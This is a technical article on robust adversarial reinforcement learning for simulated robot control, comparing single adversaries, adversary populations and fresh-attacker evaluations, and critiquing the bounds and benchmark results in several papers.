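$$e_i=R(\theta,\phi_i)-T(\theta)\ \ge 0.$$

The mean return A(θ) is then T(θ) plus the average error. The worst-k mean W_k(θ) is T(θ) plus the average of the k smallest errors, and the population minimum M(θ) is T(θ) plus the smallest error. The four quantities therefore form a descending chain:

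$$A(\theta)\ \ge\ W_k(\theta)\ \ge\ M(\theta)\ \ge\ T(\theta).$$

If one of ten adversaries holds the policy to its true minimum reward of 500 and the other nine each allow it 2,500, the mean is 2,300, the worst-3 mean is 1,833, and the population minimum is 500. The population minimum is accurate as long as one adversary is ideal, but every failed adversary raises the mean.

Small errors do little harm under any of the objectives. Suppose that for every policy, every adversary's error is at most e. Let θ_A be the policy with the highest mean and θ* the policy with the highest true minimum. Then

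$$T(\theta_A)\ \ge\ A(\theta_A)-e\ \ge\ A(\theta^*)-e\ \ge\ T(\theta^*)-e.$$

Average-case training therefore achieves a worst-case return at most e below the best achievable. The same argument applies to the worst-k mean and the population minimum. The number of adversaries, n, doesn't appear in the bound, whereas with a frozen population the possible shortfall grows in proportion to n.

During training, a designer can estimate the gap between the mean and the population minimum, but not the gap between the population minimum and the true minimum, because that would require an adversary that training has not found. If all the adversaries stop at the same mediocre disturbance, the first three quantities in the chain are equal, and the true minimum may still be far below them. Close agreement within the population therefore doesn't show that its adversaries are ideal. Vinitsky and colleagues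 found policies that did well against the single adversary from their own training run but badly against adversaries from other runs, which suggested to them a poor local optimum.

Such local optima are one source of error. An adversary learns by making small changes that lower the policy's return, and it stops when no small change lowers it further, even if a very different disturbance would be much worse for the robot. Suppose 30% of random starting networks lead to the strongest disturbance, which limits the policy's return to 500, and the rest lead to a weaker one that allows 3,000. If the policy is held fixed, a single adversary has a 30% chance of finding the strongest disturbance. With five adversaries that start independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

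The expected mean return is 2,250 with either one adversary or five, since each adversary has the same chance of success. The expected population minimum, however, drops from 2,250 with one adversary to about 920 with five. Averaging over five adversaries therefore doesn't lower the expected training score, but the policy is much more likely to encounter the strongest disturbance. This may be why populations can help even when the policy trains on the mean.

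Adversaries may also have had too few updates. Li and colleagues analysed worst-case training with an adversary that is only approximately optimal, where δ measures how far it falls short. After K updates of the policy, their bound on the average squared size of the gradient of the true minimum has the form

$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt K}+C_2\,\delta,$$

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the problem. Four times as many updates halve the first term, but no number of updates removes the second. Even with δ = 0, the result promises only that the policy approaches a stationary point, which need not be the best policy. It also assumes that the adversary's estimated objective curves upwards around a single lowest point within a neighbourhood. It therefore describes an adversary that hasn't reached the bottom of its valley, and says little about one in the wrong valley.

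A larger population makes undertraining more likely if the total amount of simulation stays fixed. Vinitsky and colleagues collected 100,000 time steps in each training round, which gives five adversaries about 20,000 steps each and eleven, the largest number they tried, about 9,000 each. The noise in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Each adversary's gradient estimate is therefore about 2.2 times as noisy with five adversaries as with one, and 3.3 times as noisy with eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues expected the policy to learn to exploit undertrained adversaries. Robustness on the Hopper roughly declined beyond three adversaries, but they did not establish that the smaller batches were the cause. Giving every adversary a full batch would avoid the problem, but n adversaries would require n times as much data.

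### How much the policy trains against the strongest adversary

Once the adversaries differ, averaging limits how much the policy trains against the strongest one. If each episode's adversary is drawn uniformly from ten, the policy faces the strongest in only a tenth of its training episodes. Under the worst-3 objective, the strongest adversary accounts for a third of the episodes that update the policy, and under the population minimum it accounts for all of them.

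The strongest adversary's share of the training data is even smaller when measured in time steps if the robot falls early. Suppose the strongest of five Hopper adversaries topples the robot after 100 steps, while the other four let it finish all 1,000. The strongest adversary then accounts for a fifth of the episodes but only 2.4% of the time steps, so the policy gets little data about the situations where it most needs to improve.

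The weights also decide which changes to the policy count as improvements. Consider a change that gains 10 points against each of nine adversaries and loses 80 against the strongest:

| Score | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| Mean over ten adversaries | +1 |
| Worst-3 mean | −20 |
| Population minimum | −80 |

The worst-3 figure assumes that the same three adversaries remain the worst. Average-case training accepts the change, and would accept any loss smaller than nine times the gain. If all ten adversaries had been ideal, each would already have been producing the strongest disturbance, so the same change would have lowered the mean by 80 as well.

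### How many adversaries would be enough?

A frozen population approximates the true minimum to within ε if every allowed adversary is within ε of some member, where distance is again the largest difference in any policy's returns. Theorem 1 in the 2023 paper by Dong and colleagues obtains such a population from a packing, a set of adversaries in which any two are more than ε apart. If the packing is maximal, meaning that no other allowed adversary can be added, then every allowed adversary is within ε of some member. This part of the theorem is correct, because an allowed adversary more than ε from every member could still be added.

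The theorem also gives a lower bound of r/ε on the number of members in a maximal packing, where r is the largest distance between two allowed adversaries. Dong and colleagues read this lower bound as a sufficient number, and Hsu and Pajic likewise present it as an upper bound.

A population can need many more adversaries than the theorem's bound. Suppose Φ contains 1,000 wind patterns and there are 1,000 walking policies, each of which scores 0 in a different pattern and 1 in all the others. Any two patterns are then at distance 1, because some policy scores 0 in one and 1 in the other. For ε = 0.5, the theorem's bound is two adversaries, but the population needs all 1,000, because leaving out any pattern would miss the only failure of one policy.

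The lower bound is also wrong. Suppose Φ contains only two adversaries, at distance 1, and ε = 0.1. The theorem implies that a maximal packing has at least ten members, but Φ has only two. The proof derives the bound from the fact that small balls around the members don't overlap. This can limit how many members fit into Φ, but it can't guarantee that there are many, because Φ may have gaps.

The bound can fail even without gaps. If the adversaries correspond to the points between 0 and 1, with the ordinary distance, the five points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a maximal packing for ε = 0.1. If they instead fill a d-dimensional cube, where the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate, covering it takes 5ᵈ adversaries, which is almost ten million for d = 10.

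Theorem 2, the result for randomly drawn adversaries, gives a number of draws that is sufficient under its assumptions. It assumes that the fixed policy's return changes by at most L_φ times the distance between two adversaries, measured in Φ itself, and that a draw lands within any distance ε of the strongest adversary with probability at least L_σ·ε. One draw within ε/L_φ of the strongest adversary is then enough to get within ε of the true minimum return, and each draw lands that close with probability at least (L_σ/L_φ)·ε.

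With L_σ/L_φ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that probability is 1%, so the 299 draws calculated earlier give a 95% chance of success. (The theorem states the inequality for the number of draws correctly, but the proof in the appendix ends with it reversed, because it divides by a negative logarithm without flipping the sign.) For returns between 0 and 1, Dong and colleagues' reading of Theorem 1 would give about ten adversaries, far fewer than 299, although they describe random sampling as a way to reduce the number.

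The restriction to one policy is the easier assumption to relax. Suppose the same 1% holds for each of a million policies. Then 1,673 draws are enough to keep the failure probability for each policy to at most 0.05 divided by a million, so the total failure probability is at most 5%. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, but the number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

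The assumption about probability is much harder to satisfy, because a close draw becomes so unlikely as the number of parameters grows. Suppose each independent parameter must land in a range that has a probability of 1%:

| Independent parameters | Probability per draw | Draws for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 3 million |
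| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

Halving ε doubles the number of draws needed if the adversary has one parameter, and multiplies it by about 1,000 if it has ten. The networks in Dong and colleagues' experiments have three hidden layers of 256 units, which means more than 130,000 parameters. Many of those parameters hardly affect what the adversary does, so the effective dimension is smaller, but it would have to be tiny for random sampling to work.

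Finding the strongest adversary is easier when adversaries learn, because a random start only needs to land somewhere from which training leads to it. That region can be large even in a space with many dimensions. If 30% of starts lead to the strongest disturbance, nine independent starts give at least a 95% chance that one or more will succeed. If only 1% do, it again takes 299 starts. Neither theorem gives this percentage, and it can change with every policy update, so an adversary that began in the right region may later be outside it.

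## How is protection against the strongest adversary measured?

The return at the end of training depends on both the policy and its adversary. Suppose one Hopper policy finishes with a return of 2,800 against its own adversary and another finishes with 900. The first policy may have the higher return because it is more robust, because its adversary learned very little, or because the second policy's adversary found the most harmful disturbance in Φ. If some allowed adversary could reduce the first policy's return to 500, but none could reduce the second's below 850, the training returns would rank the two policies in the wrong order.

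*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) tests defences in the strategy game StarCraft II against an attacker that controls one member of a team. Several defences did well against the adversaries they were trained with, but badly when the researchers froze the policies and trained new attackers. The researchers attribute this to the original adversaries being inaccurate or too weak.

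A programming error can weaken an adversary without anyone noticing. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found such an error in the code for SA-Reg, a method that penalises a policy for changing its behaviour when someone slightly alters its observations. The program searches for the worst alteration by starting at the true observation and following the gradient. The gradient is zero at that point, so the search needs random noise to move away from it, but the code made the noise far too small early in training. Most later methods built on this code and inherited the error.

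### The fresh-attacker test

A better test uses fresh attackers, adversaries that learn from scratch against the finished policy:

1. Freeze the policy, so that θ no longer changes.
2. State what the attackers may do and how hard, and keep this set Φ the same for every policy in the comparison.
3. Train an attacker from random starting parameters, with the negated reward as its reward. Repeat this with several seeds and several settings, such as different learning rates.
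4. Run each attacker against the policy for many new episodes and average the returns.
5. Take the lowest of these averages as the policy's score.
6. Do the same for policies from other training runs, and report the mean and spread of their scores.

Steps 5 and 6 treat seeds differently. The attacker's seeds are repeated attempts to find the same minimum, so only the most successful attempt counts. The mean over the policy's seeds is informative because it shows what the training method typically produces. Running the strongest attacker again on new episodes is also worthwhile, since the lowest of many noisy averages tends to be too low.

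Freezing the policy makes the attacker's task easier than it was in training, because the policy becomes a fixed part of the attacker's environment and the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An optimal attacker exists, as the StarCraft researchers note, but training may not find it. Dong and colleagues list the difficulty of the inner minimisation among the main challenges of adversarial training, and anyone who tests a policy with gradient-trained attackers faces the same difficulty.

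Apart from estimation noise, the lowest return over the fresh attackers is only an upper bound on the true minimum T(θ), as is the minimum over a population. A low score proves that the policy is vulnerable, because the tester has an attacker that causes it, but a high score may only mean that the attackers were weak. The scores can therefore rank two policies in the wrong order. Policies that score 1,500 and 1,200, for example, could have true minima of 300 and 1,100.

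Testing against more attackers can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged, so a fair comparison needs the same search effort for each policy. Suppose 1% of attacker training runs find the strongest disturbance. The chance that at least one run finds it is 26% with 30 independent runs and 87% with 200. A policy tested against 30 attackers will therefore often look safer than an identical policy tested against 200.

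### Attackers tuned to each policy

Andam and colleagues argue that most published tests use too few attackers. They trained 2,328, compared with the 30 to 200 per policy typical of earlier work. Their attackers change each component of the policy's observations by at most ε and apply no forces to the robot. The returns therefore don't apply to the force-applying adversaries of Pinto and colleagues, but the problem of finding a strong attacker is the same.

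| Attack | What the attacker learns | Settings | Attackers per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust SARSA | how much return follows each action | 144 | 432 |
| SA-RL | which altered observation to show the policy | 200 | 600 |
| PA-AD | which harmful action to provoke | 432 | 1,296 |

There are three times as many attackers as settings because each setting was run with three seeds. Testing six training methods this way took about 8,292 processor-hours per task, almost a year on a single processor.

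Andam and colleagues tested whether strong attack settings transfer between defences. They ran the 432 PA-AD settings against six defences and listed the strongest 5% for each, about 22 settings. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of 22 that share four settings have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so a tester who tunes an attacker on one defence and reuses it on another may badly overestimate the second defence's robustness. Chance could explain some of the difference between lists, because when many settings are about equally strong, which ones make the top 5% depends on luck. Comparing lists from different seeds against the same defence would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

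The same paper argues against averaging over attackers. Of five policies, the one with the highest mean and median returns over 432 attacks failed catastrophically against some of them, while a policy with no catastrophic failures ranked lower on both measures. The earlier comparison of P and Q showed the same problem with training adversaries instead of test attackers. Badly tuned attackers also raise the mean return, but not the minimum.

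Andam and colleagues therefore report both the minimum and the conditional value at risk, which here is the mean return against the strongest fraction α of the attackers. They suggest a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one elsewhere. Unlike the minimum, this measure still depends somewhat on the badly tuned attackers. If a tester doubles the list by adding attackers that do nothing, the strongest 1% contains twice as many attackers, so its mean return usually rises.

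### What the larger test found

Their own training method, Advis, needs no adversary. It reuses the episodes from ordinary training to estimate what the policy would earn under attack, by giving each episode the weight

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The denominator in each step's ratio is the probability with which the policy chose the recorded action. The numerator approximates the worst case by giving good actions the lowest probability that an allowed alteration could cause, and bad actions the highest. The estimate is the average of the returns, weighted by the product of these ratios, and training tries either to raise it or to close the gap between it and the ordinary return. Products over many steps are unstable (a ratio of 1.05 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 130), so Advis works with short stretches of each episode.

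The next table gives two returns for each method and task, without an attack and under the most harmful of the learned attackers:

| Method | How it trains | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | penalises reactions to altered observations | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | uses a pessimistic PPO objective | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
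| WocaR-RL | estimates worst-case returns with an extra network | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| SA-ATLA | alternates with an SA-RL adversary | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | alternates with a PA-AD adversary | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Advis | reweights recorded episodes | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis has the highest return under attack on all three tasks, although on Hopper it has the lowest return without an attack. SA-ATLA's result on Half-Cheetah shows why it matters to test policies against new attackers. The policy had trained against a learning SA-RL adversary, but a new SA-RL attacker still reduced its return from 5,401 to 343.

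On Walker2d, the ranking of PA-ATLA and Advis depends on the attack. Under the strongest SA-RL attacker, PA-ATLA's return was 4,701 and Advis's was 2,155. PA-ATLA was also slightly ahead under PA-AD, but under Robust SARSA its return was 1,624 and Advis's was 3,190. Advis has the higher minimum return over the three attacks, although testing with SA-RL alone would have made PA-ATLA look more than twice as robust.

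The ranking on Walker2d also depends on α. Advis beats SA-Reg when α is at most 0.02 (roughly the 47 strongest of the 2,328 attackers), and SA-Reg wins at higher values. SA-Reg does very badly against a few attackers but better than Advis against many others, so even mild averaging hides its weakness.

The results also depend on the attacker's limit, ε. Under Robust SARSA attacks on Hopper, Advis's lead over SA-Reg shrinks from 640 points at ε = 0.05 to 250 at ε = 0.075 and 37 at ε = 0.1.

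Even this test has weak points. Andam and colleagues chose each method's best configuration using the full set of attacks, then reported results on those same attacks, which favours methods with more configurations. Their listed ranges allow 135 combinations for Advis and at most 72 for SA-Reg or Radial. The score for each attacker is the mean of the middle half of episode returns (the interquartile mean), so an attacker that makes the robot fall in a fifth of episodes could leave it almost unchanged. Finally, each method had only three training seeds. The 1,000 test episodes per attack measure a particular policy precisely, but they don't show how much another training run would differ.

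Searching fewer attack settings takes less computation and may work nearly as well. Andam and colleagues also attacked PA-ATLA using random samples of 7, 14, 28 or 56 Robust SARSA settings. None of these samples produced a stronger attack than the full grid did, but the larger ones came close.

### A close reading of RACER

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, propose a variant of RARL called RACER. Its adversary receives the reward

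$$r_a=-(r_p+R(s)),$$

where r_p is the policy's reward and R(s) measures how close the robot is to falling or losing control. The adversary thus loses reward when the robot is in danger, which discourages it from finishing the robot off. RACER also penalises disagreement between the two networks that estimate future returns. The paper presents RACER's steadily rising training returns as a sign of robustness, but RACER's policy earned them against an adversary with a gentler goal than RARL's.

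The paper's main table comes closer to a fresh-attacker test. The researchers froze each finished policy and trained an adversary against it, with five training seeds per method. On Walker-Run, a simulated running task where 500 is the highest possible return, RARL scored 257.7 ± 50.3 under attack. The table also lists SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on which all the RARL variants in the table build, at 260.9 ± 55.8. But nobody attacked SAC. The comparison therefore has two of the four numbers it needs:

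| Policy | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 260.9 | no figure |
| RARL | no figure in the table | 257.7 |

The table doesn't show whether RARL is well protected, because it has no result for SAC under attack. RARL under attack does as well as SAC without one, but the attacker may have been too weak to harm either policy, in which case SAC would also have scored about 260 under attack. If SAC had instead collapsed to 50, that would be strong evidence for RARL. According to the caption, SAC has no result under attack because it has no adversary of its own, but a fresh-attacker test can be run on any frozen policy.

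The gap of 3.2 points is also far too small to interpret. If the ± figures are standard deviations over five seeds, according to the caption, the standard errors of the two means are 22.5 and 25.0, and the standard error of their difference is 33.6. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 81 points in SAC's favour to about 74 in RARL's. The data don't show that the two returns are equal, because they are compatible with a large difference in either direction.

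Even the meaning of the ± figures is uncertain. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method by the same group, which combines the estimates of five value networks. The paper's table gives exactly the same results for RARL and three other methods on Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run, but labels the ± figures as standard errors. If that label is correct, the interval is more than twice as wide.

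RACER's lead is uncertain too. It scored 299.9 ± 46.7 on Walker-Run, 42 points above RARL, with a standard error of about 31 for the difference. On Hopper-Stand, RACER scored 190.1 ± 190.7 and RARL scored 153.4 ± 111.5, so the difference is about a third of its standard error. If scores vary as much as they did on Walker-Run, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 40 points at the 5% significance level would require about 28 seeds per method, and detecting a difference of 3 points would require several thousand. UACER scored higher than RACER on Walker-Run, at 342.0, in what appears to be the same test, but the RACER paper does not include UACER in its comparison.

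The attackers seem to have been weak. On Cartpole-Balance, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, RARL scored 497.8 under attack and RACER 498.5, out of a maximum of 500. The attacker could push the pole with a force of at most 0.005 and evidently achieved very little. The description mentions only one attacker per policy and no search over settings. It also doesn't make clear whether the attacker started from scratch or from the training adversary, since the researchers write only that they "continue optimizing an adversary". In the second case, RACER's attacker would have had a gentler starting point than RARL's.

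The limits also differed between methods during training. For CAT and MixedNE-LD, two of the other methods in the table, the adversary acted through the robot's own motors instead of applying outside forces. If the final attackers did the same, those rows measure protection within a different Φ and can't be ranked against the others.

### Three tests called robustness

Researchers use "robustness" for the results of three quite different tests. One changes the physics, usually the robot's mass and the friction of the floor. Wu and colleagues do this without an adversary and average the returns over a grid of values. The test helps judge how a policy might cope with an inaccurate simulator, but the average can hide a combination of values where the robot always falls.

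A test with changed physics can be harsher or milder than an attack, so the return may lie above or below T(θ) and gives no bound on protection against the strongest adversary in Φ. QARL, the RARL variant on which RACER builds, scored 498.3 under attack on Cartpole-Balance but only 295.1 in what appears to be the changed-physics test. Heavier parts or rougher joints may affect the system in ways that an adversary with a small force limit cannot.

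A second test adds random noise to the robot's actions. If the noise stays within the adversary's limit, it counts as an allowed adversary, so the return under noise is an upper bound on T(θ). But the bound is usually very loose, because random disturbances largely cancel out. If each of 100 disturbances is equally likely to take any value between −0.25 and 0.25, the magnitude of their sum is typically about 1.4, while an attacker that always pushes the same way with full force reaches 25.

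Only the test with trained attackers searches for the disturbance that most harms the policy being tested, so it is the relevant test of whether averaging weakens protection. Even adversaries from another training run, which Vinitsky and colleagues used in their swap experiment, are a weaker substitute because they learned to exploit a different policy.

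## Does a uniformly sampled population protect better than a single adversary?

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL, which trains a policy against one adversary, with an early version of the fresh-attacker test. For each task, they trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with ordinary TRPO. They ranked each method's policies by return under attack from newly trained adversaries, and RARL's did better. This supports the basic idea of adversarial training. But the paper shows these returns only as curves and mentions no search over attacker settings, so stronger attackers may exist.

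### What one adversary achieved

RARL's policies also did well when nothing disturbed them. The table gives the return of the best policy from each method, with its standard deviation:

| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

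The mean return over all 50 policies is more informative than the best policy's return, which depends on a lucky seed. RARL had the higher mean on every task except the pendulum, where both methods reached similar returns. On the Hopper, the two methods' best policies were almost equal, but RARL's returns varied much less from run to run.

Surprisingly, training under attack can help even when there is no attack. Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) saw the same effect with a different algorithm in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and think that the adversary helps the policy explore. A robot that is repeatedly pushed off course visits more states and learns what to do in them. Part of RARL's advantage may also come from extra simulation. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but each RARL iteration includes extra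 episodes to train the adversary and can include several policy updates.

Pinto and colleagues then varied the torso's mass and the friction without an adversary. RARL's policies kept more of their return than TRPO's for most combinations of mass and friction.

The adversaries learned some non-obvious tactics. In the pendulum task, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of motion. To keep the pole from falling, the cart then had to speed up even more, which could take it out of bounds. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

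### Chasing one wind

These experiments compare one adversary with none. To see what a second adversary could add, take the robot that walks east in a wind from the north or the south, and give it three possible policies with made-up returns:

| Policy | North wind | South wind | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brace north | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Brace south | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Walk carefully | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

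Suppose the single adversary starts with a north wind. The policy learns to brace north and earns 10. The program then freezes the policy and trains the adversary, which switches to a south wind, and the return drops to 0. The policy learns to brace south, the adversary switches back, and the cycle repeats. Careful walking has the highest worst-case return, but the policy never learns it because bracing against the current wind always earns more.

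Real training takes smaller steps, so the policy may come close to careful walking as it shifts from bracing against wind from one side to bracing against wind from the other. But as long as the wind blows from one side, each update moves the policy towards bracing against it.

The returns also depend on who chooses last. The robot can guarantee at most 6 if the policy commits first and the adversary responds, but it gets 10 if the adversary commits to one wind and the policy responds. Pinto and colleagues treat these two values as equal. In this example they are equal only if the adversary may pick the wind at random. If a fair coin toss decides the wind before each episode, either brace earns 5 on average and careful walking earns 6, so the policy gets 6 whoever commits first. Vinitsky and colleagues note more generally that the full problem is a search over mixtures of policies and mixtures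 of adversaries, while most earlier methods looked for one fixed policy and one fixed adversary.

An ordinary neural-network adversary cannot produce this mixture, even though its actions are random. At every time step, it typically draws a new action from a bell curve around a preferred value. If the curve is narrow, the wind always comes from the same side and the robot can brace against it. If the curve is wide, gusts come from both sides and largely cancel out. Neither case trains the policy to handle a steady wind from an unknown direction.

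### Instability in a simple control problem

Alternating training can go wrong without neural networks. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Zhang and colleagues (2020) that RARL can be unstable even in linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory. In these problems, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control and the disturbance, and the cost is a sum of squares.

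The following example is not from Zhang and colleagues, but it shows how such a failure can happen. A cart is at distance x from its target. The policy moves it by −kx and the adversary by lx, where l can be anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The next distance is therefore

$$x_{t+1}=(1-k+l)\,x_t,$$

and the cost is the sum of the squared distances.

If the adversary pushes outwards with l = 0.6, the best reply is k = 1.6, which brings the cart to the target in one step. With the policy frozen at this value, the adversary switches to l = −0.6 and the factor becomes −1.2. The cart overshoots by more each time and is six times as far away after ten steps. Retraining the policy gives k = 0.4, but the adversary then goes back to l = 0.6, and the cart moves away from the target again because the factor is 1.2.

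Yet the policy k = 1 is safe. The factor stays between −0.6 and 0.6 whatever the adversary does, so the total cost from a starting distance of 1 is at most 1.56. Training on the average cost over two frozen adversaries, one with l = 0.6 and one with l = −0.6, would find this policy.

According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary in RARL can converge faster than the policy and produce disturbances too aggressive for the policy to learn from. The paper proposes training on the accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. An adversary that doubles its force at every step then gains only if the cost more than quadruples.

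### A weaker adversary at the start

Reddi and colleagues keep the single adversary but make it act almost at random early in training. Their method, QARL, adds two terms to the usual objective:

$$\max_\theta\,\min_\phi\; R(\theta,\phi)+\beta\,H(\theta)-\alpha\,H(\phi).$$

H is the entropy, a measure of how random a policy's actions are. Because the adversary minimises the whole expression, the last term rewards it for being random, and the temperature α sets how much. The best adversary then chooses each action with a probability proportional to

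$$\exp(-J/\alpha),$$

where J is the return that the policy can expect after that action. At a very high temperature all actions are about equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the adversary always picks the most harmful one. Game theorists call this imperfect choice bounded rationality. QARL starts with a high temperature and lowers it automatically while tracking the policy's progress. Reddi and colleagues report that it outperforms RARL in both performance and robustness on several simulated locomotion and navigation tasks.

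The wind example shows why this might work. Suppose the adversary chooses one wind per episode and the policy braces north. At a temperature of 10, the adversary picks the south wind 73% of the time. Bracing south would then earn 7.3 on average, more than careful walking earns, so the cycle continues. At a temperature of 100, the adversary picks the south wind only 52.5% of the time. Bracing south would earn only 5.25, so the policy learns to walk carefully. Both winds then do equal harm, so at any temperature above zero the entropy term keeps the adversary choosing each wind half the time, and careful walking remains the best reply. At a temperature of zero, the entropy term has no effect, and the cycle can restart if one wind's share drifts above 60%.

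But the example assumes one choice of wind per episode. QARL's adversary draws a new action at every step, so early in training the robot mostly feels gusts that cancel out. This may make training easier, as Reddi and colleagues intend, without teaching the policy much about a steady wind from an unknown side.

### What averaging over a population can and cannot do

Averaging over adversaries solves the wind problem if one frozen adversary blows from the north and another from the south. The means in the table above are 5, 5 and 6, so average-case training picks careful walking, which is also the worst-case choice.

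This depends on how often each wind occurs. If a fraction p of the episodes have a north wind, bracing north earns an average of 10p and bracing south earns 10(1 − p). Careful walking has the highest mean only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. With two adversaries from the north and one from the south, bracing north averages 6.7, so average-case training picks it even though it earns nothing in a south wind. Uniform sampling gives each adversary equal weight, but the share of each wind still depends on how many adversaries happen to produce it.

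The result also depends on the returns. If careful walking earned 4 instead of 6, one of the braces would have a higher mean at every value of p, because the better brace averages at least 5. The worst-case objective would still rank careful walking first, because its minimum return would be 4 and each brace's minimum is 0.

Vinitsky and colleagues' RAP (Robustness via Adversary Populations) trains a policy on its average performance against adversaries that keep learning. Because RAP draws one adversary per episode, the population can produce the mixture that a single network cannot. If one adversary always blows wind from the north and another always blows it from the south, the policy faces a steady wind whose direction it can't predict. The policy also has no memory beyond its last action, so it cannot easily identify which adversary it is facing.

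Vinitsky and colleagues expect the population to stay diverse on its own, because if the policy begins to brace against one adversary, another can gain by pushing from the opposite side. In the wind example, however, when the policy braces against a north wind, every adversary would do more harm by pushing from the south. Ideal adversaries would all switch together, and the population would then act like a single adversary. Only random differences between the adversaries prevent this.

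It is an open question whether the number of adversaries matters or only the mixture of behaviors. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest testing this by giving a single adversary a source of randomness as an extra input. If the program drew a random number once per episode, one network could learn to produce wind from the north for some values and from the south for others. If this worked as well as a population, separate networks would be unnecessary.

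### How RAP did on average

Vinitsky and colleagues tested populations of three and five adversaries on the Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant. They compared these with a single adversary, ordinary PPO and domain randomisation, and trained each with ten seeds. Every run lasted 700 rounds of 100,000 time steps, or 70 million in total, however many adversaries there were.

They chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by the mean return on a validation grid of altered masses and frictions. They then ran the final tests on eight further variations of each robot, in which some body parts had the highest friction in the range and the rest had the lowest. On the Hopper, for example, one variation multiplied the friction of the torso and lower leg by 1.3 and that of the floor, thigh and foot by 0.7.

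| Robot | Test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | validation grid | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper | eight variations | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | validation grid | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-Cheetah | eight variations | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | validation grid | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
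| Ant | eight variations | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Policies trained against three adversaries do better than those trained against one in every row, but the size of the gain varies a lot. On the eight variations, the gain is 75% for the Hopper, 7% for the Half-Cheetah and 2% for the Ant. Policies trained against five adversaries do slightly worse (by 3 points) than those trained against one on the Ant's variations.

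On the validation grid, the single adversary lowered the mean on the Hopper and Half-Cheetah and raised it by only 0.2% on the Ant. These results differ from those of Pinto and colleagues, whose adversary applied forces to the body.

On the Hopper, robustness roughly declines beyond three adversaries, but the initial drop is hard to distinguish from chance. Policies trained against five adversaries scored 33 points lower than those trained against three, while the standard deviations on the tests where both did well were between 630 and 920.

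### The swap experiment

The swap experiment tests policies against adversaries, which none of the tests in the table do. It used 20 trials for each pairing of a policy with the adversaries from one seed. Policies trained with one adversary failed against adversaries from other seeds, but policies trained with three did well against adversaries from almost every seed.

This is the best evidence in the paper that a population helps against adversaries, but it has two gaps. One is that, for populations, the chart shows a policy's average return over all three adversaries from a seed, not its return against the strongest one. An average of 2,000 could come from returns of 2,800, 2,800 and 400. Still, averaging can't explain the whole difference, because the population policies' averages would also have been low if they had failed against every outside adversary, as the single-adversary policies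 did.

The other gap is that the outside adversaries in the population test may have been weaker, because each received only about a third of the training data. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and respond by citing the better results under altered physics. A more direct check would be to test each group's policies against the other group's adversaries. If the population policies also withstood the adversaries from single-adversary runs, weak opponents could not explain their success.

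### The worst test instead of the mean

The paper's appendix lists the eight variations separately. This makes it possible to look up the lowest return for each method:

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 410 | 490 | 600 | 580 | 1,560 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,400 | 5,110 | 4,960 | 5,560 | 2,800 |
| Ant | 130 | 420 | 210 | 160 | 700 |

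Training against three adversaries gave a higher mean than training against one on all three robots, but a higher minimum only on the Hopper. The minima show a difference that the means miss, but they don't bound how well either method protects against the strongest adversary.

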